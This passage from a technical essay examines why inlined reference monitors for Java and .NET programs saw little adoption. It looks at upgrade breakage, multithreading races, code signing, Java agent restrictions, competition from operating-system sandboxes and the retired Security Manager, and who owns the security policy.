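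As with policy mistakes, the failures that go unnoticed are those in which the monitor misses events. Foojay's *Upgrading from Java 21 to 25* (2026) similarly separates loud from silent failures in Java upgrades, and one of its examples involves a tool that resembles a rewriter. Annotation processors generate code while the compiler builds a program. Before JDK 23, the compiler ran any processor it found among the program's libraries, but it now runs only those that the developer configures. On JDK 25, the old build command prints nothing and reports success without running the processor. If such a tool had inserted a monitor, the upgrade would have removed it without an error message.

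### Instructions and compiler conventions

Inserting instructions moves the rest of the program to new addresses, so the x86 version of SASI requires programs that behave the same after no-op instructions are added. Erlingsson and Schneider could assume this of code compiled with gcc, except for a program that computes a checksum of its own code.

SASI also relied on gcc's use of a register called `%ebp`, which always pointed to a valid place on the stack, the memory where a program keeps its local variables. SASI didn't check memory accesses through that register, which saved a good deal of time. Erlingsson and Schneider called this "a questionable trade-off", since the monitor's safety now depended on the compiler. In 2011, gcc 4.6 began to use `%ebp` as an ordinary register by default in optimised 32-bit programs for Linux. SASI's rewriter would have accepted such a program and left its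 writes through `%ebp` unchecked, so those writes could have overwritten the monitor's state.

Java's file format changed in the same year, but the resulting failure is safer. A class compiled for Java 7 or later must declare the types of the values in use at each place a branch can jump to. SASI's check before a send contains a branch, `ifeq SUCCEED`, but SASI adds no such declaration, so Java would refuse to load the class.

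Vanoverberghe and Piessens ran into similar rules on .NET. Their inserted code contains a `try` block, which catches errors, and a .NET program may not enter one while intermediate results are on its evaluation stack. The rewriter therefore had to work out the types of those results, save them in local variables and reload them afterwards. .NET also forbids entering a `try` block in a constructor before the new object is fully initialised, so they moved the affected calls into separate methods. They proved their rewriter correct for a simplified model of .NET that contains neither rule.

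Java keeps adding rules of this kind. JDK 28, due in March 2027, will preview fields that a program must set before anything reads them, according to InfoQ (2026). A rewriter that inserts code into constructors will have to follow this rule.

### Calls that a rewriter can overlook

SASI's ban on dynamic class loading breaks a program that starts to load plug-ins, but lifting the ban lets in code without checks. Polymer avoided this problem by rewriting each class as Java loaded it.

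Since Java 8, a programmer can write `in::read` to create an object that will call `read` later. The compiled program contains no ordinary call to `read`, because Java generates the code that makes the call at run time. SASI's example policy looks for the instruction `invokevirtual`, so it would miss the read even though the programmer did nothing unusual.

Vanoverberghe and Piessens worked out how to catch indirect calls on .NET. Their rewriter adds checks to the application just before and after each call. It does not modify the system libraries, partly because a phone may keep those in read-only memory.

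Suppose a policy monitors `NetworkStream.Write`. As in Java, a program can make the same call under a more general name, here `Stream.Write`. Vanoverberghe and Piessens require the list of monitored methods to include every method that a listed one overrides. The inserted code then checks the object's actual class to decide which rule applies, so that writing to a file doesn't count as sending.

A program can also define its own class, say `MyStream`, that inherits `Write` from `NetworkStream`. Calling `MyStream.Write` then runs the monitored method under a name the policy's author has never seen. Vanoverberghe and Piessens forbid programs to inherit a monitored method unchanged. The program must supply its own version, which can simply call the original, and the rewriter can find that call.

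Delegates are .NET's counterpart to `in::read`. A delegate holds a set of methods, and calling the delegate runs them all. The set can change while the program runs. When a program adds a monitored method to a delegate, the rewriter substitutes a new method that performs the check and then calls the monitored one.

These measures give complete mediation for the libraries as they were when the rewriter ran. A later version of .NET could add a new kind of `Stream` that sends data, and the type tests already inserted into programs would not cover it. The treatment of delegates also assumes that no library method gives the program a delegate that already wraps a monitored method. Vanoverberghe and Piessens report that this held for the methods they had considered so far. If an update broke this assumption, rewritten programs would keep running, but their monitors would miss calls made through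 those delegates.

### Two threads and one monitor

Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns or run at the same time. They share one monitor and its stored state. Under the policy that forbids sending after reading, suppose that thread A is about to read a file and thread B is about to send a message:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Stored state |
|---|---|---|---|
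| 1 | | Checks the state, which permits sending | *start* |
| 2 | Changes the state | | *noSnd* |
| 3 | Reads the file | | *noSnd* |
| 4 | | Sends the message | *noSnd* |

The message leaves after the read, even though every inserted instruction worked correctly. The usual fix is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. Thread B takes the lock before its check and keeps it until the send has finished. Thread A needs the same lock to change the state, so the forbidden order can't occur.

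The lock also blocks some behavior that the policy permits. If B starts to send over a slow network and A reads the file in the meantime, the program has obeyed the policy, because the send began before the read. With the lock, A has to wait, sometimes forever. Suppose B is sending a long message to A, and A will start to receive it only after reading the file. B holds the lock until A receives the message, while A waits for the lock so that it can read the file. The program hangs even though it has not broken any rule. Releasing the lock just before the send would avoid this but reopen the gap, since inserted code cannot run at the exact moment when a library call begins.

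Dam, Jacobs and colleagues proved in *Security monitor inlining and certification for multithreaded Java* (2014) that this dilemma is general. They call a policy race-free if, roughly, its verdict never depends on an order of events that inserted code cannot control. For any other policy, an inlined monitor either misses some violation or disturbs some compliant program. For race-free policies, they built a rewriter that avoids both problems.

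A rule that forbids sending until the user has approved it in a dialog is race-free. The inserted code records the approval after the dialog returns and checks for it before a send. If the program makes the sending thread wait for a signal from the thread that shows the dialog, the approval is recorded before the signal goes out, and the inserted code doesn't have to hold a lock during a library call.

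Small details can make a useful policy fail in a multithreaded program. *Provably correct inline monitoring for multithreaded Java-like programs* (Dam, Jacobs and colleagues, 2010) gives a sample policy that limits a phone application to 10,000 bytes of network traffic. The policy compares the total with the limit before each send and updates the total afterwards. If the total is 9,000 and two threads each send 1,000 bytes, both can pass the check before either updates the total, bringing the total to 11,000. Checking and updating the total in one locked step before the send would fix this, but a failed send would then use up part of the allowance.

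In that earlier paper, Dam and colleagues accepted that locks would rule out some permitted orders. They proved a weaker guarantee, that the monitor ends a program only when the program is about to break the policy.

The theorem still allows many simple policies, such as a ban on all network connections, which does not depend on the order of events. The theorem matters most when a program changes, because a monitor that worked on a single-threaded version may miss events, or hang the program, once an update adds a background thread.

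### Signatures and updates

A publisher signs a program by computing a short fingerprint of its exact bytes and using a private key to create a signature from that fingerprint. If a rewriter then adds even one instruction, the device that checks the signature computes a different fingerprint, and the check fails.

On the phones that Dam and colleagues describe in their 2010 paper, only code signed by a trusted party could run outside a strict sandbox. Rewriting a signed application would have invalidated its signature, so even a rewrite meant to restrict it slightly would have confined it to the sandbox. The paper's examples of applications that could not work there include a multiplayer game and a traffic reporter that used the phone's location.

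Someone can sign the rewritten program again, but the device must then trust that signer too. Dam and colleagues propose rewriting during installation, either on the phone or through a web service that the phone calls. They also suggest that a developer could insert the monitor before a trusted third party signs the application to certify that it keeps to a published contract. The contract for their chess game allows moves of 20 bytes each and at most 2,000 bytes in total. Dam and Lundblad (2010), in *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode*, also wanted to minimize rewriting after shipping. Their programs carry a proof of compliance, so the device doesn't have to trust whoever inserted the monitor.

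Every update changes the program, so someone has to rewrite, sign and test it again. An organisation with 50 programs and monthly updates would have to do this 600 times a year. Automating the work would help, but not if a program updates itself. Its updater may replace the rewritten copy with the publisher's new version, which runs normally but contains no monitor.

Java agents can avoid both problems. A Java agent is an add-on that can rewrite classes in memory as the program loads them. The signed file on disk stays unchanged, and the agent rewrites each new version the next time the program starts.

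### Java's restrictions on agents

Users can load a Java agent when a program starts, with a command-line option, or attach one to a program that is already running. Java's developers have been trying to restrict the second method. In March 2023, *Disallowing the dynamic loading of agents by default* (Pressler, 2023) announced that JDK 21 would forbid it unless the user opted in, a change first proposed in 2017. By May, after discussion with other developers, Pressler had softened the ban to a warning.

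According to the warning, a future release will disallow such loading by default. OpenJDK's *Implementation of Prepare to Restrict The Dynamic Loading of Agents* records that JDK 21 still allowed it and that an existing option, `-XX:+EnableDynamicAgentLoading`, hides the message. InfoQ's *Java News Roundup* (2026) reported that JDK 27 came out in September 2026. The ban was not among the nine new features InfoQ had listed for that release in August, nor was it on the August list for JDK 28.

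Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023), in *JEP draft*, call the aim integrity by default. An agent can redefine any method, so unless agents are restricted, nobody can rely on a class to behave as written. They want the application's developer, rather than a library's author, to decide whether to allow this, because only the application's developer answers to its users. To avoid sudden failures, Java's developers usually phase in such a restriction over a few years, first allowing the practice, then warning about it, and finally denying it.

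The restriction is a small obstacle for an inlined monitor. The monitor must be in place before the program's first security-relevant event, so its users would load it at startup, which Pressler's plan did not restrict. The restriction also came too late to have caused the low adoption. Java has supported agents since Java 5 in 2004 and the warning arrived in 2023, so for almost two decades anyone could have built a monitor on an official interface without this restriction.

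Integrity by default helps inlined monitors in one way, by making it easier to protect their state from reflection. SASI's policies had to ban reflection altogether to do this. Since JDK 9, a module (a group of packages with a declared boundary) can keep its private data out of reach of reflection from outside, and JDK 26 warns when a program uses reflection to change a field declared final.

Keeping an agent current is a much larger problem, as *JEP 411 Headaches*, a July 2021 discussion on OpenJDK's mailing list, shows. Firmstone (2021) maintained software that used the Security Manager to limit what its own trusted code could do. Because the Security Manager was being phased out, Firmstone was considering an agent that would insert equivalent checks into Java's libraries. One check had to go into a private method, and Bateman (2021), an Oracle engineer, answered that the method might disappear.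 Bateman thought that this case was solvable, but that nobody could patch hundreds of classes in a changing code base and "be confident that you've got everything".

Firmstone decided to stay on Java 8 for as long as it had support, and to undo some of the work done to make the software run on Java 17. This is a single case, and Firmstone was also unhappy with Java's general direction. But Firmstone wanted inserted checks, had an official tool for inserting them, and gave up when faced with the upkeep. The size of the plan mattered. Bateman noted that earlier talk of using agents had concerned only file and network access, which would have taken far fewer patches.

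### Who keeps the rewriter current

The argument that breakage kept inlined monitors out of production has three premises:

1. Platforms change often.
2. Each change requires work on the rewriter.
3. A research group has no reason to do that work for years.

It follows that the prototypes would have stopped working before many people could depend on them.

Java changes faster now than when the prototypes were new, with a release every six months compared with roughly one every two years in the early 2000s. Some platforms are discontinued altogether. The contract for the chess game names a method for sending text messages on Windows Mobile. Microsoft replaced Windows Mobile in 2010, the year the paper appeared, with a system that could not run the old applications.

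Most Java releases require a little work on a rewriter, and a few, such as Java 7, require a lot, so the premise about work is too strong as it stands. The nine features of JDK 27, for example, include a new default garbage collector and a new key exchange for encrypted connections, neither of which should affect a rewriter. Somebody still has to check the list, and a rewriter usually needs a small change before it will accept the new version number in class files.

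There is only indirect evidence that the research groups moved on from their prototypes. Erlingsson and Schneider were already building SASI's successor when they published their retrospective, and Naccio's web page stops in 2000. But Evans and Twyman had put Naccio's Java-specific details into a separate platform interface, which someone else could have kept up to date. No company is known to have done so. Breakage explains why a prototype would fail once its developers had moved on, but not why nobody took it over while it still worked.

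Erlingsson and Schneider found that their changes did not affect the correctness of programs, which seems to count against the whole argument. They credited high-level languages, which keep programmers from relying on details such as the distance between two instructions. Vanoverberghe and Piessens also report that their rewriter could handle the real applications in their project. But Erlingsson and Schneider found a bug in the code that MiSFIT inserts. It saves a register on the stack while the program writes to an array, and if the array overlaps the stack, the write can destroy the saved value. These findings all concern programs and platforms as they were when tested, while the argument is about later versions.

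Breakage is less of a problem if the platform's own developers maintain the checks. They know about new methods before release because they write them, and they can insert the checks before anyone signs the program. Sun and then Oracle maintained the Java Security Manager's checks from the 1990s until JDK 24 disabled it, by which time the checks were in more than 1,000 methods. Those checks were part of the libraries' source code, so this is evidence about maintaining checks, not about inserting them by rewriting. Rewriting could have made some of the work easier. Erlingsson and Schneider point out that adding a new check point to the Security Manager required a new release of Java, while with SASI it required an edit to the policy.

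Upgrade failures in Elasticsearch and the compatibility tests for control-flow integrity show that maintainers don't prevent all breakage. They can repair it, but only if they are willing to. Oracle had already decided that too few people used the Security Manager when Bateman objected that supporting an equivalent through agents would amount to keeping it forever.

Brittleness therefore depends mostly on who maintains the rewriter. An outsider has to discover each change after it is made and repeat the rewriting at every update, while a platform's developers can avoid much of that work. Whoever maintains it, though, the rewriter can enforce only race-free policies as long as it works by inserting checks around calls that the monitor does not control.

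## Competition from operating-system sandboxes and checks built into runtimes

Operating systems and language runtimes came with their own controls, which their vendors maintained, so an organisation could restrict a program without having to maintain a rewriter. If those controls did most of what organisations wanted, few would have looked for an inlined monitor.

### What each mechanism can observe

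An operating-system sandbox limits a whole process from the outside. The process must go through the kernel to open a file or make a connection, so the sandbox works on programs in any language, including any C libraries they load. But a system call does not show which part of the program requested the file, or why. Calls from one part of a program to another never reach the kernel.

A language's vendor chooses where to place runtime checks in its libraries. Sun put Java's file checks where a program opens a file, not where it reads or writes. According to *Methods of the Security Manager*, a chapter of a Java security handbook, checking every read and write would have slowed input and output drastically. A trusted class can therefore open a file and pass the open stream to an untrusted class, which can then read from it without another check.

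An inlined monitor can check any event that corresponds to an instruction in the rewritten code. Erlingsson and Schneider point out that SASI could forbid division by zero or restrict the value of a global variable, neither of which involves a call to a library or the kernel. But the monitor cannot check code that the rewriter cannot process. For example, a Java rewriter cannot add checks to a C library that the program loads.

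The checks also differ in how close they are to the actual operation. In Inside Java's *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager*, a member of Oracle's Java team calls a sandbox shallow if it restricts which methods the code may call, and deep if it blocks the operation itself. Suppose two methods, `foo` and `bar`, both write to a configuration file. To stop the writes, a shallow sandbox has to forbid each method by name. A simple deep sandbox checks the write itself, so it allows both methods to write or blocks both. A path-dependent deep sandbox can block the write from `foo` but allow it from `bar`, because it considers which code led to the write.

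Containers, which give a process its own restricted view of the machine, are simple deep sandboxes. Java's Security Manager is a path-dependent sandbox. Vanoverberghe and Piessens's monitor for .NET is shallow, so it needs a long list of methods to check. Polymer can monitor more deeply because it also rewrites the libraries.

### Reading files in one directory only

On OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, a program can use a single line, `unveil("/folder", "r")`, to restrict itself to reading one directory. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) gives this example along with the equivalent for Landlock, a newer Linux mechanism, which takes about a dozen lines.

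Seccomp, Linux's filter for system calls, can't enforce a rule that depends on a file's name. A program passes the kernel the memory address where the name is stored, and seccomp filters aren't allowed to read what is there. If they were, a program might pass the check with one name and then swap in another before the kernel used it.

An administrator can restrict a program to one directory without writing code, by running it in a container where only that directory is visible. In practice, the process also needs access to its own libraries and, for a Java program, the files of the Java runtime.

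The Security Manager could also enforce the rule, but only if someone granted permission for everything else the program did or wrote a custom Security Manager in Java. An inlined monitor needs the full list of methods that read files, and it has to interpret file names correctly. The name `/data/../etc/passwd` starts in the permitted directory `/data` but leads out of it. A symbolic link inside `/data` can do the same, and its name doesn't show where it leads. The kernel already has to resolve every name to open the file. For this policy, an inlined monitor takes more work than a sandbox and gives weaker protection.

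### Sending nothing after reading a secret file

The kernel handles both opening files and sending data, so in principle it could enforce this policy with one stored bit per process. None of the five mechanisms that Alhindi and Hallett studied (Seccomp, Landlock, OpenBSD's Pledge and Unveil, and FreeBSD's Capsicum) automatically changes a process's rights in this way, but they let a program give up rights as it runs. On OpenBSD, the wallpaper program *xwallpaper* starts with six groups of rights, including network access, and later keeps only the group for basic input and output.

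A program could drop its network access in the same way just before opening the secret file, but its developer would have to put that step in the right place. The program would also have to close its connections first, because the basic group still lets a process write to a connection it already has. This is reasonable protection if the developer cooperates, but a malicious developer would leave the step out.

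Java's policy files can't express the rule either. The Security Manager decides based on the methods currently in progress, and by the time the program sends something, the method that read the file has returned. Bauer and colleagues criticise this design for leaving out the program's history.

A custom Security Manager could set a flag when the program opened the secret file and refuse new connections from then on. But Java checks connections when they open, not when data goes out, so a program that connected first could read the file and send it over the existing connection. To prevent this, the Security Manager would have to deny the file to any program that had ever opened a connection, because Java doesn't notify it when a connection closes. For example, a program that downloaded an update in the morning could not open the file in the afternoon, even if it sent nothing afterward.

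SASI's two-state automaton needs little change to express the policy. The monitor should change state when the program opens the secret file, because a call that reads bytes refers to an open stream, not a file name. The monitor also needs lists of the methods that open files and send data, and a lock if the program has several threads.

### E-mailing only people in the address book

At the level of system calls, an e-mail is a sequence of bytes, usually encrypted, sent over a connection to a mail server. The same connection carries messages to every recipient, so a sandbox can't block some recipients and allow others.

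The Security Manager checks the name of the server and has the same problem. Firmstone notes in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* that developers can define their own permissions and check them in their programs. The developer of a mail program could therefore add a check on recipients, but an organisation that only used the program could not.

An inlined monitor can restrict somebody else's mail program to sending messages only to people in the user's address book. The e-mail policy for Polymer already intercepted outgoing messages and asked the user to confirm the recipients, so a search of the address book could replace that question. The policy writer would need to know where the program keeps its address book, and the policy would have to stop the program from adding a stranger to it just before sending. A hostile program could also bypass the mail library and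 connect to the server directly, so the policy would have to allow such connections only when the library opens them.

An organisation could instead check recipients on its own mail server, where they appear as email addresses. The server would need a copy of each user's address book, but nobody would have to rewrite the mail program.

The policy would also have done nothing against Melissa or the Love Bug, since their victims were in the address book.

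| Policy | Operating-system sandbox | Security Manager | Inlined monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in one directory only | Yes, with a container setting or up to about a dozen lines of code | Yes, with grants for everything else the program does, or with custom code | Yes, with a list of all reading methods and careful handling of file names |
| Send nothing after reading a secret file | Only if the program gives up network access itself | Only as a much stricter rule, with custom code | Yes, with two states, lists of methods and a lock for threads |
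| E-mail only people in the address book | No | Only if the program's developer adds a check | Yes, with access to the address book and control over other connections |

### How the Security Manager lost its purpose

The first version of Java came with the Security Manager because browsers ran applets from any web page that contained them. According to OpenJDK, applets from another machine originally could not access files or most of the network, while classes already on the user's machine could do anything. Sun then introduced signed applets, which users could give the same access as local programs.

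In Java 1.2, Sun extended the restrictions to local code, following the principle of least privilege, under which each piece of code gets only the rights it needs. Besides stopping malicious applets, the Security Manager was now also supposed to limit the damage if an attacker exploited a bug in a legitimate program.

Few developers used it for that. Even Firmstone, who wanted to keep the Security Manager, writes that most developers give up while still working out the permissions. Those who finish the policy file discover how much slower their program has become and turn the Security Manager off.

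Hosting companies also used it to keep customers' applications apart on a shared Java server. In *Run-time configurable sandboxes*, a post to an OpenJDK mailing list, Eckenfels (2015) wrote that, because of containers and hosted platforms, surely nobody considered this any more. Eckenfels guessed that the biggest remaining user might be Google App Engine, which runs customers' programs on Google's machines. This is one person's impression, but it is the clearest testimony that containers took over a job from checks inside the process.

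Applets were disappearing at the same time. Java 9 deprecated them in 2017, and JDK 11, released in 2018, no longer included the browser plug-in that ran them. Without the plug-in, browsers could no longer run Java code from untrusted web pages, and the Security Manager had been built to restrict such code.

OpenJDK proposed in April 2021 to deprecate Java's Security Manager for removal. Java 17 printed a warning when anyone turned it on, and Java 18 stopped programs from installing one at run time unless the user had allowed this. Since Java 24, released in March 2025, Java does not start if the command line enables a Security Manager.

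Mullan and Buckley report that Java developers hardly discussed the warnings, although many had moved to Java 17 or later. The maintainers of several well-known tools, including the web server Tomcat and the build tool Ant, responded by dropping support for the Security Manager.

Java's own developers had written about 4,000 tests for the Security Manager since Java 1.0, and they had to review how every new feature behaved with it on. Disabling it let them mark over 50,000 lines of code, including tests, for deletion.

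Mullan and Buckley say they never recommended the Security Manager for sandboxing entire applications. This is hard to reconcile with the design of Java 1.2, which applied the Security Manager to entire applications.

### Microsoft gives up code access security

Microsoft's .NET included a similar mechanism, code access security, from its first version. It granted permissions to code based on evidence such as where the code came from and who published it. An administrator could adjust these permissions for a whole machine or company.

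According to *Exploring the .NET Framework 4 Security Model* (Dai, 2009), Microsoft turned the machine-wide policy off by default because, though powerful, it was "extremely difficult to get right". People moved a program to a network drive and could not understand why it stopped working. Settings did not carry over to new versions of .NET, so an administrator who had built an elaborate policy for version 1.1 had to redo it by hand for 2.0.

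Dai's main reason was that the policy covered only .NET programs, not native ones, which are compiled directly for the processor. A user who double-clicks a program can't tell which kind it is. Microsoft's security team concluded that a policy for the whole machine belongs in the operating system, where it applies to both. This argument counts equally against a rewriter for .NET or Java. However good its inserted checks are, an administrator who wants to restrict everything on a machine needs another tool for other programs.

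.NET 4 kept a narrower use, in which a program that loads other people's code, such as a database server, could run that code in a sandbox with a fixed set of permissions. Even this proved hard to secure. An older feature, `Deny`, was meant to withhold a permission from the code that a method called, but that code could cancel the restriction by asserting the permission for itself. Dai writes that using `Deny` was always a security hole.

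Microsoft's own libraries did not always support code-access security. According to *Appendix D. Code-Access Security*, the first release of WCF, Microsoft's library for communication between programs, required all its callers to have full trust, so a developer who wanted to use WCF had to give up the restrictions.

Newer versions of .NET do not support code access security. Microsoft writes in its documentation that it dropped the mechanism because code had too many ways to gain privileges it should not have, and because the mechanism complicated .NET even for applications that never used it. The mechanism still exists in the old .NET Framework, but Microsoft's *SYSLIB0003* describes it there as legacy technology that no longer receives security fixes. Microsoft recommends virtual machines, containers or separate user accounts instead.

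Microsoft and Oracle both stopped maintaining checks inside the process and referred their users to the operating system. The decisions were not fully independent, since OpenJDK's proposal cited .NET's example.

### Containers or permission checks

OpenJDK's developers argue that the threat has changed. Users had reason to suspect applets, but a server mostly runs code that its operator trusts, and attackers send it input crafted to make that code misbehave. OpenJDK found that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 weaknesses on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous kinds in software. Java's libraries need direct defences against these, such as stricter processing of XML files.

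The Inside Java author, who gives a personal view, accepts that a sandbox is still useful for trusted code because it can block what the code tries to do after a successful attack, but wants that sandbox to be simple. A large application needs many permissions, and under path-dependent checks the right set depends on how the application and all its libraries work internally. An update to any library can change the set, so somebody has to analyse it again. A container or virtual machine needs only a list of what the whole process may do, and the restrictions also cover native code. The author thinks flexibility made the Security Manager ineffective, since it put most people off and most of the others used the Security Manager incorrectly.

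Firmstone objects that the danger often comes from libraries. Nearly all Java programs use third-party libraries, and without permission checks each library has all the rights of the process. Suppose a web shop needs to reach a database and a payment service. Its container has to allow both connections, so an attacker who takes over the library that resizes product photos can use them too. Permission checks could deny that library all network access.

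Firmstone concedes that the old applet sandbox failed, and blames Java's serialization (which turns objects into bytes and back) and XML parsers. The checks that Java's developers had added over the years could still limit the damage from a flaw in a trusted library, or stop a library from quietly sending statistics to its maker.

According to Firmstone, two free tools address the usual complaints about Java's Security Manager. One infers a policy file from an observed run, and the other replaces Java's slow policy code with a faster version. The developer still has to review the file and produce a new one for each Java release. The review would catch a library that sends statistics during the observed run. If a library waited a month before making its first connection, the file would not include that connection, and the Security Manager would correctly refuse it.

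Firmstone is right that a container can't separate a program's libraries from one another. A developer could separate them by moving the photo library into its own process, but the two processes would then have to exchange every photo. The Inside Java author replies that an application with millions of lines may be no safer than its libraries. That is a good reason not to treat the application as the trustworthy part, but it doesn't apply to the web shop example, where the photo library needs fewer rights than the rest of the program.

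OpenJDK's stronger argument is that Java's developers had to maintain the permission checks for everybody, while few people benefited. Firmstone's article offers policy writers better tools, but these would not have reduced the work of maintaining the checks in Java's libraries.

Both sides allow some use of inlined monitors. For an application that loads plug-ins, the Inside Java article suggests rewriting each plug-in's classes as they load, so that calls to dangerous methods go to substitutes that refuse the call or check its arguments. This is in effect an inlined reference monitor, though the article doesn't use the term. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* repeats Mullan and Buckley's suggestion of rewriting code to block `System.exit`.

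### How much of the low adoption competition explains

Sandboxes would explain the low adoption of inlined monitors if most buyers wanted only coarse limits, sandboxes provided such limits without changes to the program, and the remaining buyers were too few to support a product.

Most buyers probably wanted coarse limits, though nobody seems to have surveyed them. Alhindi and Hallett found that developers on OpenBSD mostly used the broad groups of rights for basic input and output and for reading, writing and creating files. Linux developers wanted more detail. Of the packages that used Seccomp, 79% in Fedora and 82% in Debian also checked the arguments of system calls, often with filters written in a language that resembles assembly code. The percentages count every package separately, so 97 versions of Firefox weigh heavily in Debian's figure. Even these detailed filters apply only to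 system calls, so they can restrict which open file a program writes to but not whom it e-mails.

Whether sandboxes leave the program alone depends on the sandbox. Seccomp, Landlock, Pledge, Unveil and Capsicum are all functions that a developer calls from the program's source code. Alhindi and Hallett searched the source code of nearly every package in four operating systems for such calls, and also counted how many of the processes running after a fresh installation used them:

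| System | Packages examined | Packages that call a sandbox directly | Sandboxed processes after startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | 59,893 | 406 (0.68%) | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 63,706 | 396 (0.62%) | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 7,700 | 114 (1.48%) | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 30,763 | 43 (0.14%) | 3 of 47 |

Many more packages, between 17% and 45%, depend on a package that calls a sandbox. This may mean little, since a large program counts even if it uses a sandboxed tool only for one minor task. Landlock had no users outside tests and a sample program.

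The work involved is part of the reason. A developer has to find out which system calls and files the program needs, which is much the same task as writing a policy for an inlined monitor. For *gmid*, a small server, the Seccomp sandbox took 549 lines of code, compared with 96 for Pledge and Unveil and 28 for Capsicum. Its developer also had to split the program into two processes, because under Seccomp and Capsicum any script the server started would have inherited the server's restrictions.

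But difficulty can't be the whole reason, because Pledge and Unveil are easy to use and OpenBSD's packages still rarely call them. OpenBSD's own developers wrote most of the processes that start with the system and sandboxed nearly all of them, while the developers of other software mostly did not bother, although they had the same functions available.

These figures seem to contradict Mullan and Buckley, who write that containers, hypervisors and mechanisms such as Seccomp "have wide adoption" and are relatively easy to learn. However, the study counted containers only as packages in their own right. The container tool *lxc* is one package, but an administrator can use it to confine any number of programs without changing them. Mullan and Buckley's claim is therefore sound for containers but doubtful for Seccomp as a tool for application developers. The argument that competition limited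 the adoption of inlined reference monitors must likewise be based on containers and virtual machines.

SASI and Naccio date from 1999 and Polymer from 2005. Their developers had moved on by the time Linux gained programmable Seccomp filters in 2012 and Docker, the tool that made containers popular, appeared in 2013. Containers therefore can't have taken users away from these tools, but they can explain why nobody revived the idea in the 2010s, when Java agents had made rewriting easier.

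It is also unclear how many organisations use any outside layer. In 2026 the developers of Solr, a search server, discussed what to do without the Security Manager. One suggested relying on tools that operators could already get elsewhere. Another asked how many small and medium organisations actually add containers or similar restrictions. Neither had figures. If few do, these organisations usually ran with no restriction at all, and competition from sandboxes explains little about why they did not use inlined monitors. They probably would not have written policies for a rewriter, but they might have used a monitor that the product enabled by default.

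The Security Manager did exist when the prototypes were new, and it was the closest substitute. It was free, came with every Java installation, and needed no rewriter. If organisations had chosen it over PoET or Polymer, it should have had many users, but it had few, so it can't have drawn many away from them. At most, some people may have struggled with a policy file, blamed the whole idea, and been discouraged from trying anything similar.

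A simpler explanation for both failures is that few organisations wanted detailed control inside a process. The lack of reaction to Java 17's warnings fits this, but it is weaker evidence than Mullan and Buckley suggest. Only people who turned the Security Manager on saw a warning, so the lack of reaction shows that it had few users. An organisation that wanted such control but had found the Security Manager too hard to use would have had no reason to complain.

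The search for a replacement provides better evidence. Mullan and Buckley say that Java's developers designed, prototyped and evaluated several mechanisms for intercepting calls to Java's libraries, but gave up because the use cases were too broad and the requirements "too diffuse". Some people wanted to block `System.exit`, others to log file access or confine plug-ins. There was demand, but for many small and different things, and a single product would have had trouble providing them all. A general rewriter with programmable policies would have let each user write a different policy, but each user would have had to do that work, often for a need that a few lines of custom code could meet.

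Weak demand and difficult tools are hard to tell apart from the outside, because people who wanted finer control may have decided it was not worth the effort. The removal of the Security Manager offers a partial test of whether competition from it was the main obstacle. Since March 2025, current versions of Java have had no built-in competitor to inlined monitors, and Oracle's documentation includes a working example of a rewriter. Some search servers now use inserted checks themselves, but no general product for other people's programs seems to have followed. That is what one would expect if the Security Manager had never been the main obstacle.

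## Who writes a policy and who answers for it

Inlined monitors lost a competitor when Java's developers disabled the Security Manager, but somebody still has to write an inlined monitor's policy. The policy owner is the party that writes a policy, maintains it and answers for its mistakes. An owner needs to know what the program does, or they will miss events or block legitimate actions. They also need a reason to pay for the work and the authority to restrict the program, since without that authority they can write a policy but can't put it into the program.

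Five parties could own the policy for a program that one company develops and another uses. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the program | Authority to restrict it | Reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program author | Good, except for what its libraries do | Full, until release | Weak, because misuse mostly harms the users |
| Library author | Good for the library, none for the rest | Only over the library | Weak, and spread over programs the author has never seen |
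| Platform vendor | Good for the platform, poor for any one program | Strong, through defaults and built-in checks | Good for rules that suit every program, poor for others |
| Administrator | Poor, unless the author helps | Good on the organisation's machines, if the licence allows rewriting | Strong, because the organisation suffers the damage |
| End user | Poor | Limited to what the platform and the licence allow | Real, but only for one person's device |

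Nobody in the table has all three. A company that writes a program for its own use has all three, since it is both author and administrator, but SASI, Naccio and Polymer were meant for programs that came from somebody else.

### Libraries and the applications that call them

Most programs call libraries that other people wrote, so knowledge of the code is divided. This complicates assigning the policy to the program's author, who seems the natural owner because nobody else knows the code as well.

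OpenJDK describes what happened under Java's Security Manager, which approved an operation only if all the code that led to it had permission. If $P(c)$ is the set of permissions granted to a piece of code $c$, and $S$ is all the code in the current chain of calls, the operation could use only the permissions in

$$\bigcap_{c \in S} P(c)$$

Suppose a web shop calls a photo library, which saves thumbnails in `/cache`. If the policy lets only the library write there, the write fails, because the shop's code is also in the call chain. The shop's developer has to grant the shop the same permission, although its own code never writes to that folder. If the shop calls the library through a catalogue module, that module needs the permission too.

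The library's author can stop the spread as Java's own libraries do, by using `AccessController.doPrivileged` to assert the library's permission for the write. The author then has to make sure no caller can misuse the write. If the caller may choose the file name, for example, code with no permissions can write wherever the library can. According to OpenJDK, the complexity of such rules is "far beyond the interest of most developers".

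Neither the library's author nor the shop's developer can finish this policy alone. The author knows that the library saves thumbnails but not where the shop wants them, and the developer chose the folder but may not know that the library writes files. The web server Tomcat was one of the few frameworks that came with a policy file, but developers who built on it still had to find out which permissions their own code and their other libraries needed. OpenJDK calls that challenge "practically insurmountable".

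A SASI policy would avoid the spread of permissions, which results from the Security Manager's rule about chains of calls. But the knowledge would still be divided. A SASI policy that confines the shop to one folder still needs an exception for `/cache`, and whoever writes it has to learn about the thumbnails from somebody.

Application authors also make permission mistakes in their own code. *Permission Issues in Open-source Android Apps* reports that such mistakes are frequent, and that developers fix most within a few days but leave some in place for years.

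### Contracts for phone applications

In most research on inlined monitors, whoever received the program wrote the policy. This makes sense if the program's author might be hostile, since a hostile author would not write a strict policy. But it also means that the person writing the policy has never seen the source code.

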